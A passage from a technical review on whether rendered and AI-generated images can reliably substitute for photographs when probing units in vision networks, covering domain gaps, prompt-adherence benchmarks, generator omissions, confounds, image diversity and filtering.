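A constant shift in a unit's activation is harmless only if all the images being compared come from the same source. CoSy compares generated images with control photographs, so a shift of +2 on the generated images would tend to raise the score of every description, including incorrect ones.

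A shift can also turn into an interaction inside the network. Many units end with a step that replaces negative values with zero. If renders lower the value before this step by 4, the photographic curve of 3, 5, 9 and 11 becomes 0, 1, 5 and 7. The head-on response drops by 3 instead of 4 because the step replaces its value of −1 with zero.

### Renders compared with photographs

Alcorn and colleagues' comparison of renders with photographs shows that good renders can be easy to recognise, but it doesn't measure the domain gap. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of their renders correctly, against 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The renders showed only 30 objects, which the researchers selected from about 100 partly because Inception-v3 recognised them with high confidence. They rendered each object on a plain white background from 12 directions at three distances, for a total of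 1,080 images. The ImageNet images were ordinary photographs from all 1,000 categories.

For a better comparison in the same study, Alcorn and colleagues made 116 matched pairs by taking a photograph from the web, erasing the object, and rendering a similar 3D model on the empty background in the same pose. They judged the pairs by eye and ran Inception-v3 on 56 that showed 17 objects outside the main set. The model gave the photograph and the render the same top label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%). It is hard to say whether that is high or low without a figure for two photographs of the same car in nearly the same pose. Alcorn and colleagues found elsewhere that a turn of about 8 degrees can change the label, so imperfect alignment may explain some of the 16 disagreements.

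Alcorn and colleagues also rendered scenes to match 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier failed on 98.3% of the renders too. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the classifier fails on about 97% of renders of a typical object in random poses. When the photograph looked ordinary, the classifier got about 45% of the renders right. They conclude that their 3D objects were easier to recognise than the real ones. However, they had picked the photographs because the classifier failed on them, so it might often have done better on a second photograph of the same object as well.

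Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) designed a test that largely avoids these problems. Their program, *3DB*, renders objects in chosen combinations of pose, background, texture and other factors, and records where a vision model fails. They found, for example, that the classifier ResNet-18 is sensitive to what is inside a coffee mug. Its label stayed the same for every mixture of water, milk and coffee at only 20.7% of viewpoints. They then physically rebuilt some of the rendered scenes to check that their findings also held for real ones.

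1. They made a 3D model of a real studio room, matched its materials and lighting, and obtained 3D models of real objects.
2. For each object they selected ten renders, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had not.
3. They put the real object in the same place and pose, using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view.
4. They took a photograph and ran the classifier on it.

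The classifier got the render and the photograph both right or both wrong in 85% of cases. Because of the even split in step 2, unrelated results would agree half the time, however many photographs the classifier got right. Agreement of 85% means that the classifier was 70 percentage points more likely to get a photograph right if it had got the render right than if it had got the render wrong.

This is the strongest evidence here that findings about pose from renders also hold for photographs. But it comes from a careful copy of a single room, and the test varied the objects' positions and orientations, not their texture or contents. Label correctness is also a coarse measure, since a unit could lose half its response without changing the label.

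Leclerc and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. If the gap depends on material, a tuning curve for material measured on renders will have the wrong shape. The gap also seems to depend on the object. On a white background in an easy pose, ResNet-18 recognised the baseball in 100% of renders and the bowl in 17.5%. For ImageNet photographs of the same categories, the figures were 66% and 84%. Part of the difference must come from the particular bowl they used and from the plain background, but no single correction for the effect of rendering would fix both figures.

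### A million scenes in three versions

The most complete set of matched images is MPI3D, which Gondal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They put a robot arm in a closed, evenly lit box and had it hold 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. Seven factors vary: six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours, and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. The set contains every combination:

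6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 photographs.

They then rendered all these scenes twice, once simply and once as realistically as they could. The realistic renders are practically indistinguishable by eye from the photographs.

Gondal and colleagues trained 270 small networks on the three versions, using methods that encourage each unit to follow a single factor. Networks trained on renders did clearly worse at this on photographs. The paper plots these results, which vary widely, but *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) gives numerical results for its own method, DEAR, on the photographs and the realistic renders.

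| Network trained on | Score on photographs | Score on realistic renders |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Realistic renders | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The first row matters most for probing because its network was trained on photographs and then given renders. To compute the score, one holds a factor fixed, lets the others vary, and finds the unit whose response varies least. The score is the share of trials in which that unit correctly identifies the fixed factor. Adding a constant to a unit's responses doesn't change how much they vary, so a constant shift would have left the score at 0.96. The score fell to 0.56, so the responses changed by more than a constant shift, even though people can hardly tell the two sets of images apart.

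The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary vision models. A network trained only on images of the inside of one box may come to depend on small details, such as the colour errors of a particular camera, but one trained on a million varied photographs is less likely to.

More realistic renders brought no visible benefit in one test on MPI3D. Gondal and colleagues asked whether renders could help in choosing a training method and its settings for use on photographs. The best choice on the realistic renders beat a random choice on photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the simple renders. The difference may be noise, and the test concerned the choice of a method rather than the responses of a unit.

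### Inside the network

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, compared how individual hidden units respond to photographs and generated images. They trained the convolutional network InceptionV3 to recognise scenes from SUN2012, a collection of annotated photographs, and recorded the activations of the 64 units in its last hidden layer. For each of 793 test photographs, they generated one counterpart from a prompt listing the objects in the photograph and another by image-to-image generation from the photograph itself, with a denoising strength of 0.35. They repeated the experiment with another network, ResNet50V2, and 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a similar collection. As a control, they compressed or blurred the SUN2012 photographs.

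The last column of the table counts only cases where a unit's description, such as "bathtub", matches an object in the photograph and the unit's response to each image is above zero.

| Images compared with the photographs | Units with a lower average response, of 64 | Cases in which the photograph gives the higher response |
|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, generated from text | 42 | 65.7% |
| SUN2012, generated from the photograph | 53 | 74.0% |
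| ADE20K, generated from text | 38 | 71.8% |
| ADE20K, generated from the photograph | 37 | 53.6% |
| SUN2012, JPEG compression | 12 | 47.8% |
| SUN2012, mild blur | 22 | 50.8% |
| SUN2012, medium blur | 37 | 57.1% |

Generated images often activate these units less than photographs do, and a mild loss of quality doesn't explain the gap. But the direction of the gap differs between units. With images generated from text, 22 of the 64 units in the first network did not respond less on average. An experimenter therefore can't estimate the gap on a few units and apply that correction to the rest.

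Sen Sarma and colleagues also report that when a photograph drove a unit to at least 80% of its maximum, the unit responded less to the image generated from text in 95.9% of cases. Most of this difference probably comes from selecting the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since almost any other picture of the same things will activate it less. Even a compressed copy of the photograph produced a lower response in 67.7% of such cases, although compression made little difference overall.

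The gap may also come from differences in the images' content rather than their appearance. A generator given a long list of objects may leave some out. The published prompt also includes the word "interior" for every scene, which doesn't suit the snowy mountains and skyscrapers that several of the units respond to. Images generated from the photograph should have fewer of these problems, and for ADE20K they do come close to the photographs, with a median difference of 0.10 in the matching cases, against 1.47 for images generated from text. The pattern was similar when FLUX.1 replaced Stable Diffusion, with differences of 0.16 and 1.12. This suggests that much of the gap for images generated from text is due to missing or altered content. The SUN2012 results point the other way, but Sen Sarma and colleagues noticed distortions in the images generated from low-resolution photographs in that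 set.

The drop also seems to be larger when the image contains what the unit responds to. For SUN2012 images generated from text, the average drop in the matching cases was 0.74, while no single unit's average drop over all images was more than about 0.60. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first leaves out responses of zero. Still, one would expect a larger drop for preferred content from units whose responses can't go below zero, and it would make units look less selective than they are.

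A method for detecting generated images provides clearer evidence of an interaction between blur and image source, though for whole layers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, blur an image slightly and measure how far its representation moves in each layer of a CLIP model. The representation moves farther for generated images than for photographs. The difference was largest in a middle layer, the thirteenth, where this measure alone separated generated images from photographs with an average AUC of 0.93 over eight generators. So a middle-layer unit's tuning curve for sharpness might look different on generated images, and a comparison of final outputs would underestimate the problem. The detector doesn't show how much any one unit changes, since it can combine tiny differences across a whole layer.

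A unit can also be a direction in a layer's activity, which researchers estimate from example images of a concept. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) finds only partial agreement between directions estimated from photographs and those estimated from generated images. Directions from different batches of generated images also resemble one another more than directions from different batches of photographs do, probably because the generators produce a narrower range of examples. The choice of images therefore determines which unit researchers study, as well as affecting how strongly it responds.

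Geirhos and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks process natural images differently from synthetic images optimised to activate a unit. Researchers sometimes cite this as a result about synthetic images in general, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) does. But the optimised images look much less like photographs than good renders or diffusion images do, so the result is weak evidence about either.

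### How a generator's style affects a score

LINE, the labelling method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, searches for the phrase whose generated pictures activate a unit most. Researchers can use it to test whether the choice of generator affects which phrase the method selects.

1. It scores ImageNet's 1,000 category names on 50 photographs each. The five best names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard, with new scores from generated images.
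2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new phrase.
3. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws five pictures of the phrase, with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. The unit's average response to the five pictures becomes the phrase's score and goes onto the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes one more phrase that summarises the best three. LINE returns whichever phrase has the highest score.

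For unit 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on places, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the second round the language model proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11. In the third it proposed "weightlifting". This scored 1.46, which remained the highest score. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. On average, about a quarter of LINE's final labels are phrases not on the initial list.

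Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on 100 units from each of six networks. They used CoSy, which also generates its test images with SDXL, and a second test that uses only photographs. In the second test, an image-text matching model rates how well a unit's description fits each photograph in a large collection, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's responses.

| Method | CoSy, AUC | CoSy, MAD | Correlation on photographs |
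|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

When LINE used FLUX.1 instead of SDXL to find labels, the labels did consistently worse only on test images generated by SDXL. On those images, the switch lowered both CoSy scores in all six networks. On photographs, it raised the correlation in three networks and lowered it in three. In a direct comparison on 100 units, the responses to the best phrases from the two generators did not differ significantly.

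To see why, one can write the average response to pictures of a phrase t from a generator G as

R(t, G) = A(t) + B(t, G),

where A(t) is the average response to photographs that fit the phrase and B(t, G) is the domain gap. LINE picks the phrase with the highest R, so it favours phrases with a high B as well as a high A. Suppose that "weightlifting" and "gym" have the same A for some unit, but SDXL draws weightlifters under dramatic spotlights and the unit also responds to strong contrast. LINE will pick "weightlifting". CoSy will then have SDXL draw weightlifters again, probably with the same spotlights, and confirm the choice. FLUX.1 might favour "gym" instead, and CoSy would give that label a lower score, although photographs support both equally.

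If B were the same for every phrase, the phrases would rank in the same order with either generator, and LINE would tend to find the same labels. The drop suggests that the gap varies from phrase to phrase, which is an interaction. Style could be the cause, but FLUX.1 may also be able to draw some phrases that SDXL can't, and CoSy would penalise those labels too. In both cases the score depends partly on the generator.

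The effect is small, and LINE with FLUX.1 still scores higher overall than the older methods. But it reversed one comparison, in a ResNet18 trained on places, where LINE's MAD fell from 3.77 to 3.51, below CLIP-Dissect's 3.63. A greater worry is that the correlations are close to zero for every method, so the test that avoids generated images only weakly supports any of these labels. This is partly because most photographs in a large collection are unrelated to a given label.

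Zaigrajew and colleagues encountered the gap again when they used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the unit's response to almost nothing, as it should if the label is right. But the editor sometimes returned a picture of a different size, and they suspect that the change in size itself lowered responses. One could control for this by having the editor change something irrelevant, such as a cloud, and subtracting any resulting drop in response.

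### A test that would settle it

None of these studies measures the tuning curves of individual units in an ordinary vision model on both photographs and matching synthetic images. For renders, MPI3D already provides most of the material. It has the same million scenes as photographs, simple renders and realistic renders, so one could run a standard ImageNet model on all three. But its objects are plain geometric shapes, which would reveal little about a unit that responds to school buses, so a decisive test would add familiar objects.

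1. Photograph several real objects, including a few buses, at measured angles and distances and under several kinds of light. Scan each object and its surroundings, and render the same views.
2. Repeat all the photographs on another day with another camera.
3. Record the responses of units from early, middle and late layers of several networks. Choose the units before looking at how they respond to these images, to avoid the selection effect in the 95.9% figure.
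4. For each unit and factor, compute d(t) and divide its variance by the variance of the photographic curve. Do the same for the two sets of photographs. Leave out units that hardly respond to the factor, because dividing by a variance near zero gives meaningless results.

The second set of photographs provides the baseline that Alcorn and colleagues lacked. If two sets of photographs give a typical ratio of 0.05 and renders give 0.06, tuning curves from renders are about as reliable as those from photographs. If renders give 0.45, as in the invented example, a curve from renders can't be trusted without a check. The result may well differ between angle and material, and between early and late layers, in which case experimenters would learn which factors they can safely study with renders.

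Generated images are harder to test in this way, because no real bus corresponds to the one in the picture. One approach is to pass each photograph through image-to-image generation at several low strengths, have people confirm that the angle, colour and objects are unchanged, and compute the same ratio. This measures the effect of the generator's style with the content held nearly constant. Repeating it with two or three generators would show whether they all change the tuning curves in the same way. If they do, a correction might work; otherwise, a curve from a single generator needs support from at least a second generator or some photographs.

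## Does a text-to-image model draw what was asked, and only that?

A generated picture of a school bus can look exactly like a photograph and still be a bad probe image. The bus may be the wrong colour, adding "at night" to the prompt may make it smaller as well as darker, or fifty pictures may all show nearly the same bus. Text-to-image models have become much better at including what a prompt asks for, but some evidence suggests that their pictures have also become less varied.

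### When the requested thing is missing

Take a unit that responds perfectly to some concept, so that any picture containing it gives a higher response than every control photograph. Suppose that only a fraction q of the pictures generated from the correct description contain the concept, and that the rest affect the unit no more than the controls do. The pictures with the concept win all their comparisons with the controls and the others win half, so CoSy's AUC is

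AUC = q + (1 − q)/2.

At q = 0.6, the correct description scores only 0.8, so a wrong description could beat it. For example, if the generator always draws a lorry when asked for one, and the unit responds more strongly to lorries than to 85% of the controls, "lorry" scores 0.85. The other CoSy score, MAD, shrinks in proportion to q, so a value of 5 becomes 3.

An experimenter who knows q can correct for the misses. The AUC of the pictures that do contain the concept is (AUC − (1 − q)/2) / q, so a measured 0.74 at q = 0.6 becomes 0.9. But this works only if the failed pictures really do resemble the controls, and often they won't. In general,

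AUC = q · A_hit + (1 − q) · A_miss,

where A_hit and A_miss are the scores of the correct and the failed pictures. A generator that draws yellow buses when the prompt asks for blue ones is an example. For a unit that responds to yellow, A_hit is 0.5, because blue buses leave it at chance, and A_miss is 1. With q = 0.6, "blue school bus" then scores 0.7 instead of 0.5.

### How often current generators miss

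The usual measure of prompt adherence has been GenEval, a 2023 benchmark with 553 short prompts. It uses an object detector to find the requested objects and CLIP to classify their colours. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed. The figures for SDXL, the generator that CoSy and LINE use, come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), and those for three recent commercial models come from *WeLM-Image* (2026).

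| What the prompt specifies | SDXL (2023) | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 98 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Two objects | 74 | 96.2 | 89.1 | 94.4 |
| Number of objects | 39 | 88.4 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| Colour of one object | 85 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 91.5 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 15 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| A different colour for each of two objects | 23 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 70.5 |

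If we take these percentages as q, a perfect unit for a single common object could reach an AUC of 0.99 with SDXL, but a perfect unit for one object to the left of another could reach only 0.58, close to chance. With GPT-Image-2, the limit for position rises to 0.92. Misses therefore probably had little effect on CoSy's check on category names, but a low score with SDXL is almost no evidence that a description involving a spatial relation is wrong.

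The true rates for the newer models are probably higher than those in the table. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people judge each picture that eight generators made from the GenEval prompts. Compared with these human judgments, the automatic score was 2.4 points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% against 93.1%). When a language model first expanded the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures. The best generators in 2025 were therefore already close to a perfect score on short prompts about everyday objects.

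Longer prompts are harder to draw correctly. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts with three to ten elements each (objects, attributes, counts or relations). People judged that Gemini drew 99% of the objects and 91% of the attributes correctly, but only 70% of the counts (from two to seven) and 70% of the positions. Gemini got every element right in 58% of the three-element prompts, 42% of the five-element prompts and 4% of the ten-element prompts. Its average success rate on a single element was 84.4%. If errors were independent, that rate would give 60%, 43% and 18%, which is close to the results for three and five elements but well above the result for ten.

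The newest results come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of 801 deliberately difficult prompts, including one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The table gives some of the pass rates in per cent. The last column is for pictures drawn by programs that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote.

| Kind of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
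|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 10.4 | 40.8 |
| Space and 3D | 11.2 | 18.4 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Contrary to common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 38.4 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| All nine kinds | 23.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 40.5 |

These numbers can't be used to estimate q for an ordinary probe image, because Hu and colleagues picked the prompts for their difficulty. They do show that the best image models still fail at exact quantities and geometry. Much as with rendering, pictures drawn by a program match the request more closely but look worse. GPT-6 Astra's program-drawn pictures scored 4.61 out of 10 for appearance, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

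Viewpoint has the least evidence. The prompts in GenEval and GenEval 2 describe where objects are relative to each other, not which side of them the camera sees. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) includes orientation and perspective among its spatial tasks, and success on individual tasks ranges from 26% to 83% for GPT Image 2 and from 17% to 87% for Nano Banana 2. But these success rates don't measure how many degrees an object is from the requested viewpoint, which is needed to plot a tuning curve.

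### Concepts that generators omit or add

Benchmarks detect only the omissions that someone thought to test for. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without a list of what to test for.

1. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge web collection on which the tested generators had trained. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky each drew a new picture from every caption.
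2. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, turned the original and generated images into feature vectors.
3. A sparse autoencoder split each vector into a few active concepts out of a possible 32,000.
4. For each concept k, they compared its average activation on the generated images, a_gen, with its average on the originals, a_web:

δ(k) = σ(a_gen(k) − a_web(k)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

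A δ of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which corresponds to a drop in average activation of more than 2.2, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

All four generators tended towards omission. The distribution of δ had a longer tail on the suppressed side, with a skewness between −0.23 for Kandinsky and −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. The δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated much less with PixArt's (0.41) and Kandinsky's (0.46). For instance, only Kandinsky left out pans. A second generator can therefore reveal some omissions, but not those that all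 generators share.

The concepts in this study are units of a vision model, so the domain gap can affect them. A concept might respond less to a generated bird feeder than to a photographed one, even when the feeder is there. Some web captions also describe their images badly, and a generator can't draw what a caption leaves out. The omissions in the examples that Bohacek and colleagues show are visible to the eye, so these problems can't explain the whole effect, but the number of real omissions is uncertain. The four generators are now old, and a newer one may well draw bird feeders.

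Concepts that were rare in the original images tended to have larger discrepancies, a pattern that is likely to outlast the specific examples. This weakens the case for text-to-image models where it is otherwise strongest, for unusual descriptions that no 3D library covers.

### Materials that look right

A generator can also draw something the prompt's writer didn't intend. *Material fictions* took the names of 32 materials from a database of measured reflectances and gave them to DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v2, adding only the word "sphere". In the database "cherry" means the wood, but both generators drew the fruit. For "Ipswich pine", Midjourney drew a sphere in front of a pine forest. An automatic labelling method that passes short phrases straight to a generator runs the same risk.

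The study mainly tested whether people see generated materials as they see rendered ones. Participants looked at three spheres at a time and chose which of the outer two was more like the middle one in material. The researchers used these choices to compute a map for each set of images, with similar materials close together. The map for the renders had a correlation of 0.55 with the Midjourney map and a nonsignificant 0.28 with the DALL-E 2 map. The two generators' maps were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

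In a second experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the materials on three shapes, each fixed by a depth map. This time the material maps for the three shapes agreed well with one another (correlations of 0.76 to 0.84) and moderately with the renders (0.57 to 0.73). Wood, fabric and metal were arranged roughly as in earlier work with photographs. Both the generator and the control over shape changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which caused the improvement.

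None of this shows that the materials are physically accurate. A diffusion model doesn't calculate how light leaves a surface, and a convincing chrome sphere may reflect a room that could not exist. *Material fictions* argues that generated images can be convincing without being physically plausible, but it measured only how similar the materials looked and left physical accuracy for later work. The generators date from 2022 and 2023, but GenOlympiad's low scores for physical consistency suggest that the problem remains.

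How much this matters depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a unit responds to "polished metal", it may be enough that people see polished metal in the pictures. But a tuning curve for gloss requires a reflectance value for each picture, which generated pictures don't have.

### When something else changes too

Suppose a unit responds only to the size of a school bus. Its response is 0.25 for each per cent of the picture that the bus fills. An experimenter generates 20 pictures of a school bus in daylight and 20 at night. The generator tends to draw night scenes from farther away, perhaps because it was trained on photographs of whole streets at night.

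| Share of the picture the bus fills | Average response, daylight | Average response, night |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 (16 pictures) | 10 (4 pictures) |
| 20% | 5 (4 pictures) | 5 (16 pictures) |
| All pictures | 9 | 6 |

The unit's average response falls from 9 in the day images to 6 in the night images because the average size of the bus falls from 36% to 24% of the picture. At 0.25 per percentage point, that 12-point drop accounts for the whole difference, so the result is not evidence that the unit prefers daylight. A leak like this can also hide an effect. If the unit did respond more strongly at night, by 3, the two averages would be equal and the light would seem to have no effect.

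Measuring the bus in every picture solves this example, because within each row the response is the same by day and by night. This works only if the day and night sizes overlap. If all 20 night buses had been small and all 20 daylight buses large, no comparison could have separated the effect of size from that of light. A conditioning map would avoid this problem by fixing the size in advance. Measuring size also doesn't address leaks that the experimenter hasn't thought of, such as headlights or a wet road.

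Image editors also make changes that weren't requested, as the changed picture sizes in the LINE experiments showed. Programs that rewrite prompts add unrequested details. In an example that Kamath and colleagues gave to their rewriting model, a request for a green bus and a purple microwave becomes a paragraph that also specifies a glossy finish, large clean windows and empty seats. If such a program expands the daylight prompt and the night prompt separately, the two may differ in many details besides the light. It is safer to expand one prompt and then change only the words about light.

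Generators add some things whatever the prompt. If a generator puts a heavy shadow under every animal, a unit that responds to dark patches beneath objects will score well for "dog", "cow" and "horse", because CoSy's control photographs have fainter shadows. Comparing generated dogs with generated cows, instead of with photographs, would expose the mistake. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) looks for such additions by using a separate vision model to check each picture against four yes/no questions about unrequested styles. An experimenter could do the same with questions about headlights, wet roads and shadows.

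### When the images are too alike

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether better generators make better training data for classifiers. They used thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025 to draw 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, including school buses. For each generator, they trained a classifier on those pictures alone and tested it on photographs. When the prompt was just the category name, accuracy tended to fall as the generators got newer, and generators with higher GenEval scores gave worse classifiers.

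To see why, they measured density and coverage. Density is high when many generated images lie close to real ones, as measured by CLIP features. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Several of the generators that made poor training data had high density and low coverage, so their pictures clustered around a few typical photographs. In samples from newer models, the object often sits in the centre against a blurred or plain background. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated pictures easily, so each picture was a good example of its category, but the set as a whole lacked the variety of real photographs.

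The generated images also reproduced fine texture less well than shape. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained some classifiers on depth maps estimated from the images, which keep only shape, and others that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The shortfall compared with training on real images was larger for texture than for shape. Generated images may therefore test a unit for "curly dense coat" less faithfully than a unit for the outline of a bus.

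This finding may not carry over to probing, which makes different demands on images than training a classifier does. A narrow set of clear pictures can be enough to show that a unit responds to school buses at all. The study also left out commercial models, and one result from Bohacek and colleagues conflicts with the study's finding. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on people's preferences reproduced the concepts in the original images more closely. However, their prompts were captions of particular images, which leave a generator less room to produce a typical picture instead.

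Probe results from a narrow set of images may not generalise. Suppose a unit responds to school buses only when they fill the frame against a plain background, as they do in 30% of photographs of school buses. If 95% of the generated buses look like that, the unit's measured activation rate for "school bus" will be about 95%, roughly three times the rate for photographs. The standard error doesn't show this bias. If the responses to 50 such pictures have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.14, which looks precise but measures only the uncertainty about the kind of bus the generator usually draws.

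### Filtering with a second model

The usual defence against missing objects is to have a separate vision model inspect each picture and discard the failures. If the filter accepts a share t of the correct pictures and a share u of the wrong ones, the fraction of correct pictures among those it keeps is

q′ = qt / (qt + (1 − q)u).

With q = 0.6, t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the filter keeps 58 out of 100 pictures, and q′ is 0.93. The AUC of a correct description rises from 0.8 to 0.97. Even a mediocre filter helps a lot if its mistakes are random.

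A detector used to filter generated images can reject correct ones. GenEval's detector mistook a correctly drawn toothbrush for a bird. Kamath and colleagues suspect this was because its training photographs showed toothbrushes in bathrooms or hands and birds in the sky. A filter with this bias tends to discard images that show an object outside its usual surroundings. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to a school bus on a street and 2 to one on a snowfield, and the generator correctly draws 20 of each. The true average is 6. If the filter accepts every bus on a street but only 5 of the buses in snow, the average rises to 8.4, which hides much of the unit's dependence on the street.

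Filters can also be far too strict. In *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for steering generators, the language model GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval's checker had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. Newer checkers also have trouble with verbs such as "chasing". In GenEval 2, four recent generators averaged 65.0% on verbs when people scored them, but 31.4% when a vision-language model did.

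A vision-language model's judgement of a picture depends heavily on how it is asked. On 117 difficult questions in GenOlympiad, a model that answered directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first had to mark its evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each object, and a simple program then counted the boxes. But marking sometimes fails when objects are very small, overlap or nearly match the background in colour, and Hu and colleagues leave those pictures out of the score. In a night scene, leaving them out could remove the darkest and smallest buses and so change the measured effect of light.

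The filter should also have as little as possible in common with the model under test. If both rely on CLIP, for instance, they may miss the same errors, and the filter will favor pictures that the unit also responds strongly to. For a single unit with 50 pictures, a person can check them by eye, preferably before seeing the responses. But people can misjudge such pictures too. In the GenEval study, all three judges agreed in only 85.1% of cases.

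### More seeds, more prompts, better generators

Using many seeds reduces random variation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that a benchmark score based on one picture per prompt has a standard error of about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and that using four seeds per prompt halves these errors. More seeds also give a better estimate of q, but they can't remove a bias. In the example with the night buses, the false effect of light would still be 3 after two thousand pictures.

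Varying the prompts increases diversity more. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the category names with detailed captions of real photographs, coverage rose and the classifiers improved, although texture hardly did. They also compared 500 captions per category with 100 captions used five times each. The generators that had gained most from captions lost more of that gain than the others when captions were repeated, so rerunning a prompt with a new seed does not replace writing a new one.

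Prompts taken from captions of real photographs reproduce the correlations in those photographs, such as yellow buses on suburban streets. A program can write the prompts instead. *Generate Any Scene* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a graph of objects, attributes and relations, fills it in from lists that include 28,787 objects and 1,494 attributes, adds details such as style and viewpoint, and turns the result into a sentence. An experimenter could use this to combine every colour of bus with every setting equally often. That would balance the prompts, but not necessarily the pictures, and the generator could get each added detail wrong. At Gemini's success rates on GenEval 2, going from three elements in a prompt to six would cut the share of fully correct pictures from 58% to 36%.

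Better generators help most with missing objects. Scores for relative position alone rose from 15% with SDXL to over 80% with the current commercial models. They help less with sameness. *WeLM-Image* also reports a second benchmark, on which GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro all score 0.87 for following the prompt, but 0.17, 0.24 and 0.20 respectively for diversity. An experimenter choosing a generator should therefore compare both scores.

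Rewriting the prompt can help an older generator catch up with newer ones. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), prompts expanded by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on relative position from 22% to 60%. In GenOlympiad, the same language model raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall pass rate from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its pass rate on space and 3D fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Longer prompts don't seem to help much with difficult geometry, and a depth map is a more promising way to get a bus at a chosen angle.

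## How much control survives when a diffusion model repaints a rendered scene?

The labels of a hybrid image come from the scene file, so if the depth map shows a bus 30 degrees from head-on and the finished picture shows it at 40, the response is plotted at the wrong angle on the tuning curve. Random errors of this kind only blur the curve, but consistent ones change its shape. Suppose the generator turns every bus a third of the way towards a three-quarter view at 45 degrees, because photographs of buses often show that view. Buses meant to span 0 to 90 degrees would then span only 15 to 75. If a unit's true response rises steadily by 8 from head-on to side-on, the measured curve would rise by only 5.3.

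### One face in four versions

The most direct comparison is *BLURD* (Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad, 2024), which made face images of the same people with a renderer and with a diffusion model, and varied how much information the diffusion model received from the render.

1. Blender renders a person from detailed 3D assets, including individually modelled hairs. A script can set seventeen factors, and the released dataset varies nine of them: age, gender, race, hair style, hair colour, beard, shirt colour, background and camera angle.
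2. Blender also saves a depth map, a normal map and a mask of each part, such as the hair or the shirt. A further step reduces the render to a coarse grid of colours, the spatial palette.
3. A template turns the same factor values into a prompt.
4. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on realistic pictures draws the person. In the full method it uses the prompt, both maps and the palette, and it starts from the render with some noise added. The denoising strength is 0.2, so only the last fifth of the process runs.

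People then rated the realism of a sample of images from 1 to 5.

| Version | What the diffusion model receives | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Render | (no diffusion model) | 2.42 |
| Text only ("Unleashed") | prompt | 4.19 |
| Text and maps ("Tempered") | prompt, depth, normals | no rating |
| Full hybrid ("Harbinger") | prompt, depth, normals, palette, render | 3.98 |
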